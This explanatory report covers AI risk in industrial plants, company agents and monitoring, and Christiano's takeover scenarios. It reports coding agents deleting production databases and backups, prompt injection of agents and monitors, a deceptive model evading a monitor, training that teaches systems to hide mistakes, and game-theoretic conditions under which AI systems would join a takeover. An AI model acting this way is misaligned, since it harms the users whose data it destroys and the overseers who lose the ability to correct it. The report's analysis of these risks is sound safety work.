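When plants depend on remote AI services, a single failure can affect many of them at once. Lee asks what would happen if an AI supplier went out of business and its product disappeared overnight. CISA says every AI-enabled process should be able to go back to ordinary automation or manual work. Without that fallback, an outage that would otherwise only reduce a plant's efficiency may force it to stop.

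Power grids and AI also depend on each other. A grid operator may use AI to forecast demand, while the data centre that runs the AI needs electricity and water. After a large blackout, the operator could lose the forecasts just when it needed them to restore power. Data centres have backup generators, so this would happen only in a long outage or a fuel shortage. In *From Code to Concrete*, Kolasky calls for stress tests to find out whether a failure in one part of the AI infrastructure would spread. Until operators run such tests, nobody can say how serious this risk is.

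### A dosing error at a water plant

An invented example shows how a model's mistake could reach the public, and where ordinary equipment would stop it. A treatment plant takes water from a river, adds chlorine to kill germs, and supplies 150,000 people. Mud and plant matter in the water use up some of the chlorine, so the dose has to be large enough to leave a little over. On a normal day the plant adds 2 milligrams per litre, of which 1.5 are used up and 0.5 remains. An AI model predicts how much chlorine the water will use up and sets the dose directly.

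Then the worst storm in decades washes soil and leaves into the river. The water now uses up 2.5 milligrams per litre, so the right dose is 3. The model was not trained on water like this, so it predicts that the water will use only 0.7 and sets the dose at 1.2.

| Stage | Effect of the error | What conventional equipment does |
|---|---|---|
| The model sends the dose to the controller | The controller receives 1.2 instead of 3 | A fixed limit in the controller blocks any dose below 1.8, but 1.8 is still too low |
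| Treated water reaches the outlet | No chlorine remains, and germs may survive | A separate chlorine sensor triggers a hard-wired switch that stops the outlet pumps |
| The plant stops supplying the town | People could run out of water | A storage tank supplies the town for 12 hours while operators set the right dose by hand |

The hard-wired switch solves the problem because it responds to the actual state of the water, while the fixed limit fails because the engineers chose it for normal river water. If the model had only advised the operators, one of them might also have noticed that the river was brown and rejected the dose.

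An outbreak in Walkerton, a small town in Ontario, suggests how much this equipment matters. In May 2000 bacteria got into the town's water supply, which had too little chlorine to kill them. Seven people died and about 2,300 fell ill. The public inquiry concluded that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors would have prevented the outbreak. No AI was involved. The staff had kept false records of chlorine levels, so human control does not guarantee safety either.

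The protection can also be expressed as a multiplication:

rate of harm = rate of dangerous errors × chance that the shut-off fails when needed

If the model makes one dangerous error a year and the shut-off fails one time in a hundred, unsafe water reaches the town about once a century. A thousand plants like this would have about ten such events a year. But these estimates hold only if the two failures are independent. If the plant uses one chlorine sensor for both the model and the shut-off to save money, a faulty reading can cause the model's error and also keep the shut-off from working. Staff tired of false alarms may also bypass the shut-off. CISA lists safety-process bypasses among the main dangers of putting AI into these plants.

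Even when the shut-off works, it replaces a health risk with an interruption in supply. That is worthwhile if operators can restore the dose within 12 hours, but the tank will run dry if nobody at the plant remembers how to do so by hand.

Power grids have similar protections. Relays disconnect a line or transformer when the current becomes dangerous, regardless of what other computers are doing. These disconnections often make a blackout larger, because they shift load onto other lines, but they also keep the equipment intact, so most customers get their power back within days. Replacing a large transformer can take years, so an AI error would be much more dangerous if it also defeated the relays at many sites. That would take either a design flaw that the relays share or a deliberate attack.

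### Attackers with AI, and plants that can't see them

AI used by attackers and AI installed at a plant are separate sources of risk. Attackers can use AI to break into a waterworks that has none, and they can mislead a plant's AI without using any themselves. Only the AI installed at plants is part of AI's spread into industry, but most of the recent evidence concerns attackers' AI tools.

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October in campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the bureau didn't name the attackers or specify which agencies they had targeted. The warning gives no indication that anyone has used AI to damage machinery.

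Four days earlier, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model had failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The simulated network was a company's, and disrupting a physical process would usually take further steps, including getting into the plant's own network and learning how the process works.

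Weak network security may make those steps easier. Dragos' *Launched*, an announcement of its annual review, reports that the company found poor separation between the office and plant networks in 81 percent of its assessments, and adequate monitoring of the plant network in only 46 percent. Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* estimates that fewer than 10 percent of plant networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring. The 46 percent figure is higher partly because it comes from organisations that let Dragos inspect them, which probably care more about security than most. Dragos (2025) reported that in a 2025 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, one organisation in eight could see every stage of an attack on its industrial systems.

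Dragos sells the monitoring that it finds lacking, so it has an interest in gloomy figures, and its estimate depends on how it defines "meaningful". Lee also reports that organisations with comprehensive monitoring contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry. Some of that difference must have other causes, since a company that pays for good monitoring probably also has more and better security staff. But the low level of monitoring is plausible, because many plants use old equipment that was not designed to keep security records.

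Poor monitoring also makes it harder to learn from accidents. After an explosion, investigators need to know whether the cause was an intruder, a worn valve or a bad recommendation from a model. If nobody recorded the commands, they may never find out, and other plants will continue to use the same model. Waymo can restrict all its cars at once, but no company could do that for all those plants.

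AI can also help defenders. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report, recommends that the US government support AI-based defences for industrial systems as well as basic security. A monitoring model that only reads data can detect unusual commands but cannot issue any, so monitoring is one of the safer first uses of AI in a plant.

### Normal accidents and highly reliable organisations

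The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack or time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its mistakes rarely become disasters. When a system has both properties, small faults can combine and spread before anyone works out what is happening.

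Perrow's main example was the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which each fault was minor or familiar on its own. A relief valve stuck open, while a light in the control room made it appear closed. The operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

Perrow classed most manufacturing as simple and loosely coupled, power grids as tightly coupled but fairly simple, and chemical plants as both complex and tightly coupled. AI could move some of the safer systems towards that last, more dangerous group. At an industrial fair in Shanghai in October 2026, Black Lake Technologies showed more than ten AI agents that handle quotations, engineering, scheduling and order tracking. The agents share information about each order, so later plans adjust when something changes. This saves time,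 but an error in an early step can reach later ones before a person sees it. CISA's guidance lists a greater risk of cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions".

AI can also loosen coupling. If a model predicts a generator failure 30 days ahead, engineers have that long to respond instead of a few minutes. A company gains slack this way if it keeps the same spare parts and staff, but if it cuts both because forecasts have improved, it may end up with as little slack as before and a more complicated system.

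The best-known reply to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley. From the 1980s they studied organisations that ran dangerous and complex systems with very few serious accidents, including US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations trained constantly, had backups for people as well as machines, and treated small errors as warnings. They also gave authority over a problem to whoever knew most about it. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who saw a hazard could stop flight operations.

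Perrow's supporters object that a good record may partly reflect luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The lack of any accidental nuclear explosion seemed to favour the Berkeley group, but Sagan found a long series of close calls, some caused by safety measures, and concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better.

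The organisations in the Berkeley research had many experienced people who knew their equipment well, so the research is encouraging for industrial AI only where that is also true. A utility that adds an AI adviser and keeps its engineers could work in a similar way, but one that replaces them with AI gives up much of what made the carriers safe. AI is also harder to know well, because a model may behave differently after each update and staff can't always find out why it made a particular recommendation.

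Whichever theory is right, the number of people an accident kills depends largely on what is at the site. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people. The operators had switched off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, and other safety equipment was out of service or too weak for such a large leak. A model with control over a plant in that condition could cause mass death by itself, while the same model at a well-protected plant would probably cause only a shutdown.

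Perrow later argued, in *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), that governments should reduce the amount of dangerous material in one place, because prevention will sometimes fail. This limits the harm whether the cause is an AI error, an attack or a flood. Washington's main sewage works, for example, had kept tank cars of chlorine gas within a few miles of the Capitol. Within weeks of the September 2001 attacks, it replaced the gas with a liquid bleach that can't drift across a city. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on protecting essential services, similarly expects many good solutions to come from outside cybersecurity.

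## AI agents inside ordinary companies and the work of monitoring them

An AI agent at an ordinary company, which has no chlorine tank or turbine, can damage only what the company's software can reach. That still includes customer records, bank accounts and programs that other businesses rely on. Agents are also likely to become far more common in offices than in control rooms, which makes them harder to monitor.

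### What an agent needs

An agent consists of a model and tools. The model, usually a language model, selects the next step. The tools are functions it can call, such as one that searches the company's files or one that sends an email. The agent also needs permissions, which determine the accounts and data that its tools can reach.

A hypothetical agent that chases late payments reads the list of unpaid invoices, looks up a customer's contract, writes a reminder and sends it. After each step, the software gives the result to the model, which chooses the next step. The same model could only draft the reminder for somebody else to send if it had no email tool, and it could also cancel the debt if it had permission to edit the accounts.

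*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) defines an agent's "action space" as everything its tools allow it to do. Autonomy is separate and depends on how often the agent has to wait for a person. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68 percent typically allowed their agents no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

An agent's tools also make it a target for attackers. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. An agent that can only read might then give its user a wrong answer, while one that can make payments might send money to the attacker.

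### A count of 177,000 tools

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, set out to measure how much agents can do. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard introduced in November 2024. To let agents use a calendar, for example, a developer publishes a small program called an MCP server, which contains one or more tools.

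Stein searched for MCP servers on GitHub, where programmers share code, and on Smithery, a directory of such servers. The search covered the 16 months to February 2026 and produced 73,338 candidates. Stein removed duplicates, servers that no GitHub user had marked with a star, and entries that weren't MCP servers or didn't describe their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

A language model then sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. To check the model's labels, fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81 percent of the time.

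| What the tool does | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads data | 51% | 32% |
| Analyses data | 13% | 3% |
| Acts | 36% | 65% |

The table shows downloads for the whole period. Over that time, the share that went to action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent. For tools from registered companies, it rose from 21 to 71 percent.

Most of the increase came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. An agent can use them to do almost anything a person can do at a screen, so downloads give little indication of what the tools are used for. A programmer might install one only to check that a web page loads properly, and it would still count as an action tool. Stein also had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. The study is good evidence that developers are giving agents the means to act, but download counts don't measure how often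 agents act. It also leaves out companies' private tools, which may be the most sensitive.

Stein estimated the stakes by matching tools to occupations and using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with many more action tools than other high-stakes fields. A few servers help to manage medication, file taxes or navigate drones, but the tools for high-stakes occupations usually handle less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for instance, process images rather than authorise prescriptions.

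The number of servers that can make payments grew 34-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, from 47 to 1,578, which is about 8 percent of all the servers in the study. The total number of tools grew 36-fold over the same period, so payments seem to have remained about the same share of what agents do.

Ranking tools by occupation can also miss danger. Systems administration counts as medium-stakes, although an administrator's tools can delete every record a company has.

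People may also do less and less of the work of making the tools. In January 2025, 6 percent of new servers showed signs that an AI coding agent had helped write them, and by February 2026, 62 percent did. Stein warns that if agents start building their own tools whenever they need them, researchers will no longer learn much by counting public tools.

### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). North Korea denied any role.

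Binance published its own account five days after the theft. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the hackers had learned who his colleagues were. In September they contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and put him through several rounds of fake interviews. For the last round, he downloaded a coding test that infected his computer, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026).

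On 20 October the hackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start withdrawing money. Binance received an alert about the large transfers, but the hackers were still taking funds nearly four hours after the first theft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. The company lost time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke the hackers' access, as Greig reported in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026). Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion, and Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

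Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new thing about the Binance hack was the AI, which belonged to the victim. Fake recruiters, tampered software, stolen credentials and overly broad permissions are all familiar, he told The Jerusalem Post, and "none of it required a model" (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). He says security experts have spent years asking what hackers could do with AI, but few have asked what hackers could do with the AI that companies already use.

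Other evidence supports him. The hackers laundered the money by moving it to a new wallet every 25 seconds, but the co-founder of Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, thinks this was probably ordinary automation under human supervision rather than an AI agent.

It is much less clear that the hackers needed Binance's AI tool. The published accounts don't explain what the tool did, or even whether it was an agent, and the hackers destroyed many of their traces. Binance has since hired three security firms, including Google's Mandiant, to review its procedures, according to *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026). For now, the theft is better evidence that intruders will use anything with broad access than that AI made it possible.

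Intruders did the same with conventional software before companies had agents. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network-management program, and about 18,000 customers installed it. Hijacking Binance's internal AI tool exposed only one company, but an agent sold to thousands of companies could give an attacker the same reach as the SolarWinds update.

The theft killed nobody, and its closest connection to catastrophic risk is probably through weapons funding. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, says North Korea uses stolen money to fund its weapons of mass destruction. That connection doesn't depend on AI, but it means weak security at an ordinary company can have consequences far beyond its customers.

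### Accidents without an attacker

Agents have also done damage when no hackers were involved. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent had misinterpreted a routine task and took nine seconds to delete the data, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours.

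When an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database with a single command, the company's hosting provider, Railway, deleted the backups too, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The command, reproduced in Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, included an access token, so Railway's system treated it like any other customer request. Deletions made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but those made by a program took effect at once. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs.

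This was a good repair because it works whatever the reason for a deletion and protects all of Railway's customers, not only PocketOS.

Amazon had a similar but more disputed incident in December 2025. Four people told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a customer-facing system, and that Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment. The Decoder reports a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blames an employee's misconfigured access controls, and says the same problem could have occurred with any tool or with manual commands. It also says that the problem affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem.

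Both accounts could be correct, since the permissions limited how much harm Kiro could do and Kiro decided what to do within those limits. Amazon's explanation is still not very reassuring for a company about to deploy hundreds of agents, because the company would have to set every agent's permissions correctly.

Such accidents also happen outside technology companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished season of a television programme. These losses were serious for the people involved, but each affected only one organisation and its customers.

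### Five million actions a day

Companies can try to catch harmful actions by monitoring their agents, but nearly everything an agent does is harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms can create a lot of work. Suppose a large company has 10,000 agents that each take 500 actions a day, or 5 million in total. If an automatic monitor checks every action and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, it produces about 5,000 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 417 hours, which is a day's work for 52 full-time reviewers. If the agents also run at weekends, the company needs about 73 reviewers to cover the whole week.

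Suppose also that one action in a million is harmful, so there are five real cases a day. Even if the monitor flags all five, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Each reviewer examines 96 alarms a day and sees a real case roughly once every two working weeks.

The general formula uses h for the share of actions that are harmful, s for the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and f for the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags:

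share of alarms that are real = hs ÷ (hs + (1 − h)f)

When harmful actions are very rare, the result depends mostly on f. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor in the example could wrongly flag only one harmless action in a million, a thousandth of its current rate. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 1999 that the same arithmetic limits systems for detecting intruders in computer networks.

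Speed is another problem. An agent can delete a database in nine seconds, so a five-minute review comes too late unless the software holds the flagged action until somebody approves it. Holding actions would not slow the agents much, because with 5,000 alarms a day among 10,000 agents, each agent would stop about once every two days. But companies would need reviewers at night, and reviewers would be under pressure to approve quickly because every held action delays someone's work.

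### Why monitoring may become cheaper

A company doesn't have to examine every action equally closely. Reading a file or making an easily reversible change rarely needs review. If only 1 percent of the actions in the example are hard to undo, the monitor can concentrate on 50,000 a day, and can even flag them at ten times the rate.

| What the company monitors | False alarms a day | Full-time reviewers |
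|---|---|---|
| All actions, wrongly flagging 0.1% | 5,000 | 52 |
| All actions, with a second monitor that dismisses 98% of false alarms | 100 | 1 |
| Hard-to-undo actions only, wrongly flagging 0.1% | 50 | About half of one |
| Hard-to-undo actions only, wrongly flagging 1% | 500 | 5 |

Measures like Railway's 48-hour delay therefore limit the damage from a mistake and reduce the number of actions that people have to check. Their main weakness is that someone must decide in advance which actions are hard to undo. General-purpose tools make this difficult, as Stein notes. A tool that only transfers cryptocurrency has an obvious risk, but a click in a web browser might open a news story or approve a payment.

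Monitoring also has economies of scale. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to build and maintain a good monitor, plus $400 per agent to review alarms. A company with 100 agents pays $10,400 per agent, while one with 10,000 pays $500. The larger company can also improve its monitor faster because it has more examples to learn from. If its agents take five harmful actions a day, it collects about 1,800 examples a year, while the smaller company collects 18 at the same rate per agent. A security firm that monitors agents for many small companies could offer them the same advantages.

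This reply is convincing for common mistakes, so the cost of monitoring probably won't stop companies from deploying agents widely. It is less convincing for the failures that matter most here, because a kind of failure that happens once in ten years provides almost no examples to learn from, however many agents a company has. Adding agents also increases the number of harmful actions the monitor misses, unless the monitor improves too.

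### When the monitor is also an AI

No company could hire enough people to read 5 million actions a day, so the first monitor has to be software, and increasingly it is likely to be a language model. A language model can use context that a simple rule would miss, so it might detect that an agent assigned to fix a spelling mistake is about to delete a customer's account.

But a monitor may share the weaknesses of the agent it checks, or of another monitor. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions, and an alarm from either one stops the action. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 percent, or about 18 harmful actions a year in the example. If the second monitor misses half of what the first misses, about 91 get through. If they always make the same mistakes, 183 get through, and the second monitor adds cost without catching anything more. Language models often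 make the same errors, even when they come from different companies, so the number is likely to fall between 18 and 183.

An attacker can make monitoring harder by hiding instructions in a web page, because a monitor that reads the page to understand what the agent is doing may follow them too. The company can show the monitor only the action the agent wants to take, but then the monitor has less information to judge whether the action makes sense.

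Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research studied a harder version of the problem in *AI Control* (2023), where the model doing the work may be trying to deceive its monitor. Because a second copy of the same model might cooperate with the first, they tested arrangements in which a weaker but more trustworthy model checks the work and passes the most suspicious cases to people. A weaker model is less likely to join in a deception, but it may miss a clever one.

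Fixed rules are cruder than AI monitors, but they don't share a language model's weaknesses. For example, a bank's payment system can refuse any transfer above €10,000 that a person hasn't approved, and hidden text can't override that rule. The rule won't stop a hundred transfers of €9,000 unless it also limits the daily total, so companies will probably need both rules and AI monitors.

### Who can see what

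Monitoring also depends on who has the information. At least four organisations were involved in the PocketOS accident, and each could see different information. Anthropic made the model, another company made the coding agent, Railway stored the data, and PocketOS gave the agent its task.

| | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests to its model from many customers | What happens in a customer's systems afterwards |
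| Cloud host | Commands that reach its servers, and the account behind them | What the agent's task was |
| Employer | The task, the permissions and the result | Whether agents at other companies are failing in the same way |
| Regulator | What companies publish or report | Most of what agents do each day |

The developer has the best chance of noticing a fault that affects many companies, but some business customers don't allow it to keep their data. If a customer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer sees nothing. The employer knows most about any single agent, unless its staff set up the agent without telling anyone. Goemans and colleagues treat cloud hosts as a separate level of governance. Hosts have the great advantage of being able to delay or block a command whichever model produced it.

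These partial views matter most when each action looks harmless by itself. Suppose agents manage spare cash for 500 companies, and all of them read the same false report about a bank. Each agent moves its company's deposits elsewhere, which it has permission to do. Each company sees only its own sensible transfer, but together the transfers cause a run on the bank. Stein mentions such "agent bank runs" as a possible danger, but notes that large-scale risks of this kind from agents are mostly theoretical and have not yet occurred.

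The UK AI Security Institute has been working with the Bank of England on using Stein's method to track the growth of payment tools. This could give the Bank early warning that agents are gaining a new way to move money, but detecting the run in the example would require data on the transfers themselves. Stein suggests that financial authorities track agents' share of all transactions and how correlated the agents' actions are.

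### Registers, identifiers and incident reports

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes several ways to make agents easier to monitor, including activity logs and identifiers. An identifier is a label on an agent's requests that shows whose agent it is. If an agent starts flooding a hospital's booking system, the hospital could use the identifier to contact the owner or block only that agent.

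Identifiers would help more with accidents than with attacks, because a criminal can leave the identifier off or steal a valid one, as Binance's attackers used stolen credentials. Websites could refuse agents without an identifier, but only if they can tell an agent from a person, which is difficult when the agent uses an ordinary browser.

A register would list the agents in use, along with the model behind each one, its permissions and its owner. If researchers found a dangerous flaw in a model, the authorities could use the register to warn everyone who relied on that model. But a company may start an agent for a five-minute task and then shut it down, so a register of every agent would be enormous and always out of date. It would be more practical to register only lasting deployments with dangerous permissions, such as those that can move large sums or change the settings of industrial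 equipment. This shorter register would also show how many essential services depended on the same model, which the user counts in the EU's AI Act can't show.

Logs and registers create privacy and security risks. A full record of an agent's work includes the customer data it handled, and a national list of powerful agents would help attackers choose targets. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that practical, legal and technical obstacles may rule out some of the measures they propose.

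Incident reports are already common, but most of them are voluntary. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from news coverage, and an AI wrote the summary in its entry on PocketOS. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes both the newspaper's account of the Kiro outage and Amazon's reply. Neither can include accidents that companies have kept secret. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from Cyera, which sells security software, counts 188 cases in which agents did harm without an attacker. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents were running and how many accidents went unreported.

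Laws that require incident reports tend to cover only some AI systems. Article 73 of the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, usually within 15 days of learning about them. A coding agent doesn't normally count as high-risk, so an accident like the one at PocketOS would probably not have to be reported under that article. Yet the PocketOS accident revealed a weakness at a hosting company that many other businesses used.

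People must also be willing to report problems. Segal points out that an employee who downloaded something dangerous during a job interview has a strong reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting they were looking for another job. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish such employees. American aviation has followed a similar principle since 1976. NASA collects confidential reports of mistakes and near misses, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for AI agents could collect near misses that don't make the news, such as a reviewer stopping a deletion just in time.

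## The scenario in which AI runs most of the economy

The strongest argument that the spread of AI itself leads to catastrophe starts from the possibility that an economy run mostly by AI might have few people left who understand the equipment and can manage without the software. Recovery from the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 depended on such people, who restored services by hand.

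### Goals that are easy to measure

The best-known version of the argument comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop training AI on human feedback. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expects catastrophe to come from AI systems that firms and governments have already put to work everywhere, rather than from a single malicious machine that takes its creators by surprise.

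Machine learning tries many actions and repeats those that score well, so it suits goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, or to persuade a voter than to help the voter decide whom to support. Christiano fears that AI will pursue the measurable goal so effectively that meeting it no longer achieves the real one.

Donald Hobson, who commented on the essay, suggested an example, illustrated here with invented numbers. A city has 1,000 burglaries a year, and victims report 800 of them. Better patrols would prevent a tenth of the burglaries and cut the reports to 720. A longer report form would make a quarter of the victims who now report give up, cutting the reports to 600 without preventing any burglaries. A system trained to lower the number of reports would choose the longer form.

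Hobson argued that people would soon notice such tricks and correct the system. Christiano agrees that this will work for a while. But as the economy becomes more complicated, spotting the tricks also becomes a job for AI, which developers train on measurable results too. Profits and crime figures may keep improving while companies manipulate their customers and officials hide their failures. People may really be getting richer as well, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

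Organisations pursued bad targets long before AI. Ben Garfinkel, another AI researcher, has pointed out that people have relied on more and more such targets since the Industrial Revolution, while life has kept getting better. This is good evidence that a society can survive bad targets as long as people can notice and replace them, but weaker evidence about a society that relies on AI to notice them.

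### Systems that seek influence

The essay also describes a more sudden failure. Training keeps the versions of a system that perform well, but good performance doesn't reveal the reason for it. An embezzler may be an excellent employee for years to get access to the accounts. Similarly, a system that aimed to gain influence would perform well in training, because developers deploy the systems that do.

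Nobody knows how often training would produce such a system. Christiano considered it very plausible that this would happen by default. He also saw reason for hope, because developers change a system gradually, so it may learn the intended goal before it is capable of this kind of strategy.

Influence here includes control of the military as well as persuasion. Carl Shulman, who also studies AI risk, complained that readers had missed the prospect of AI controlling armies, and Christiano replied that he considers military control a central example. The scenario could therefore end in mass death, not just a badly run economy.

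At first, influence-seeking systems would mostly be useful. A few might fail visibly, as when an automated company runs off with its customers' money, and developers would fix them. If developers were good at fixing small failures, there might be no medium-sized failures to alarm governments.

Christiano writes that eventually "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems fail together. A war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack could start one. Some systems would malfunction because their training did not cover the new conditions, and their failures would create unfamiliar conditions for other systems. In the confusion, influence-seeking systems would have more to gain by seizing control than by continuing to cooperate.

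### When people can no longer recover

Whether people can recover depends partly on whether repairs finish before supplies run out. Let s be the share of essential services that a failure stops, r the share that people can restore each day, and T the number of days that stocks of food, fuel and medicine last. People recover in time if:

s ÷ r < T

Suppose stocks last 30 days and people can restore 2 percent of services a day. A failure that stops 20 percent of services takes ten days to repair, while one that stops 80 percent takes 40 days, which is longer than the stocks last. If workers have lost their skills and can restore only 1 percent a day, a failure that stops 40 percent also takes 40 days. The calculation is crude because partly restored services would make the stocks last longer. But it shows how diffusion can make a failure harder to survive, by increasing the share of services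 that stop together and by slowing repairs, and neither change is visible until something fails.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, reread Christiano's essay about a year later and became less confident in this part of it. He found it too vague about which systems would have to fail and whether AI would need to control armies or only infrastructure. The criticism is fair, since relays protect power lines regardless of what other computers do, and a country with hand-operated valves and full grain stores could survive a very large software failure.

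A failure without hostile systems would leave people free to rebuild. They could install an older model, or retrain staff over several years. Christiano's version is permanent because powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards and people can't get rid of them. His catastrophe therefore requires both dependence and misalignment, since people who did not depend on the systems could switch them off, and aligned systems would help with the repairs.

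A society could also reduce its dependence on AI before anything failed, but Christiano expects this to be very expensive. A company that kept a full human staff as a backup would have higher costs than its competitors every year, and the benefit would go mostly to other people.

### AI that monitors other AI

Christiano's later talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* assumes an economy in which AI designs and runs factories, warehouses and data centres. AI also writes most code, makes most trades and would fight any war. It does much of the work of deploying more AI, so people no longer have to understand a task before they automate it.

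The less people understand a system's decisions, the more they have to judge it by results. In the talk's scenario, other AI systems also do most of the monitoring, because people are too slow and know too little. Christiano doesn't think this is bad in itself. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems acting together could eventually take over, but people don't give them that ability until they have good reason to believe the systems wouldn't use it.

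Judging by results could also teach a system to hide its mistakes. Suppose an AI system disables a server, and its developers give it a low score. Training might teach the system not to disable servers, or to make sure nobody finds out when it does. Either lesson would lead to fewer recorded failures, and Christiano doesn't know which one training would produce.

When an audience member objected to his account, he conceded that people would understand AI systems better if there were fewer of them and each deployment involved more human labour. Suppose a thousand engineers each work 2,000 hours a year. In a year, they could spend 2,000 hours on each of a thousand deployments, but only two hours on each of a million.

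He added that some risk would remain if almost any single element of his story were removed, because each one makes the situation only a little worse. On this view diffusion is a risk factor, but a catastrophe could still happen with few deployments. Qureshi (2026) takes a similar position in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Qureshi describes widespread automation as a background condition that makes other AI risks more likely, since a system that already has a crucial role in the economy is better placed to gather the resources for a takeover.

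When Christiano gave the talk, he thought people would probably have been fine if every system trained with deep learning had turned against them. This suggests that the scenario was far from reality then. He put the chance of his conclusions being right at tens of percent.

### Whether AI systems would restrain one another

In a reply to Christiano's essay, Ngo argued that AI systems with a lot of influence would also have a lot to lose, so they would police one another and help prevent a collapse. He compared them to world leaders, who could cause chaos by all launching coups on the same day but have little reason to.

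The argument depends on what happens to the systems that stay out of a takeover. Let v be what a system has now, g the extra it would gain by joining a successful takeover, and p the chance of success. Suppose a system that joins a failed takeover loses everything.

| What happens to a system that stays out of a successful takeover | It gains by joining if | With v = 9 and g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps what it has | p > v ÷ (v + g) | p is above 90% |
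| It loses everything | p > v ÷ (2v + g) | p is above 47% |

Ngo's reply is strong if a system that stays out keeps what it has, because it would then join only if success was nearly certain. The reply is weaker if the winners take everything, since staying out is then risky too. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who answered Ngo, pointed to early twentieth-century China, where many military commanders became warlords at around the same time without a strong agreement to act together.

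An AI system's chance of rebelling successfully also depends on how many other systems join. In his talk, Christiano compares this to a revolt or a coup. If no other systems are rebelling, one that rebels will fail, so all of them behave well, but if all the others are rebelling, joining is safe. Either situation can last, and a shock such as a war could move the world from one to the other.

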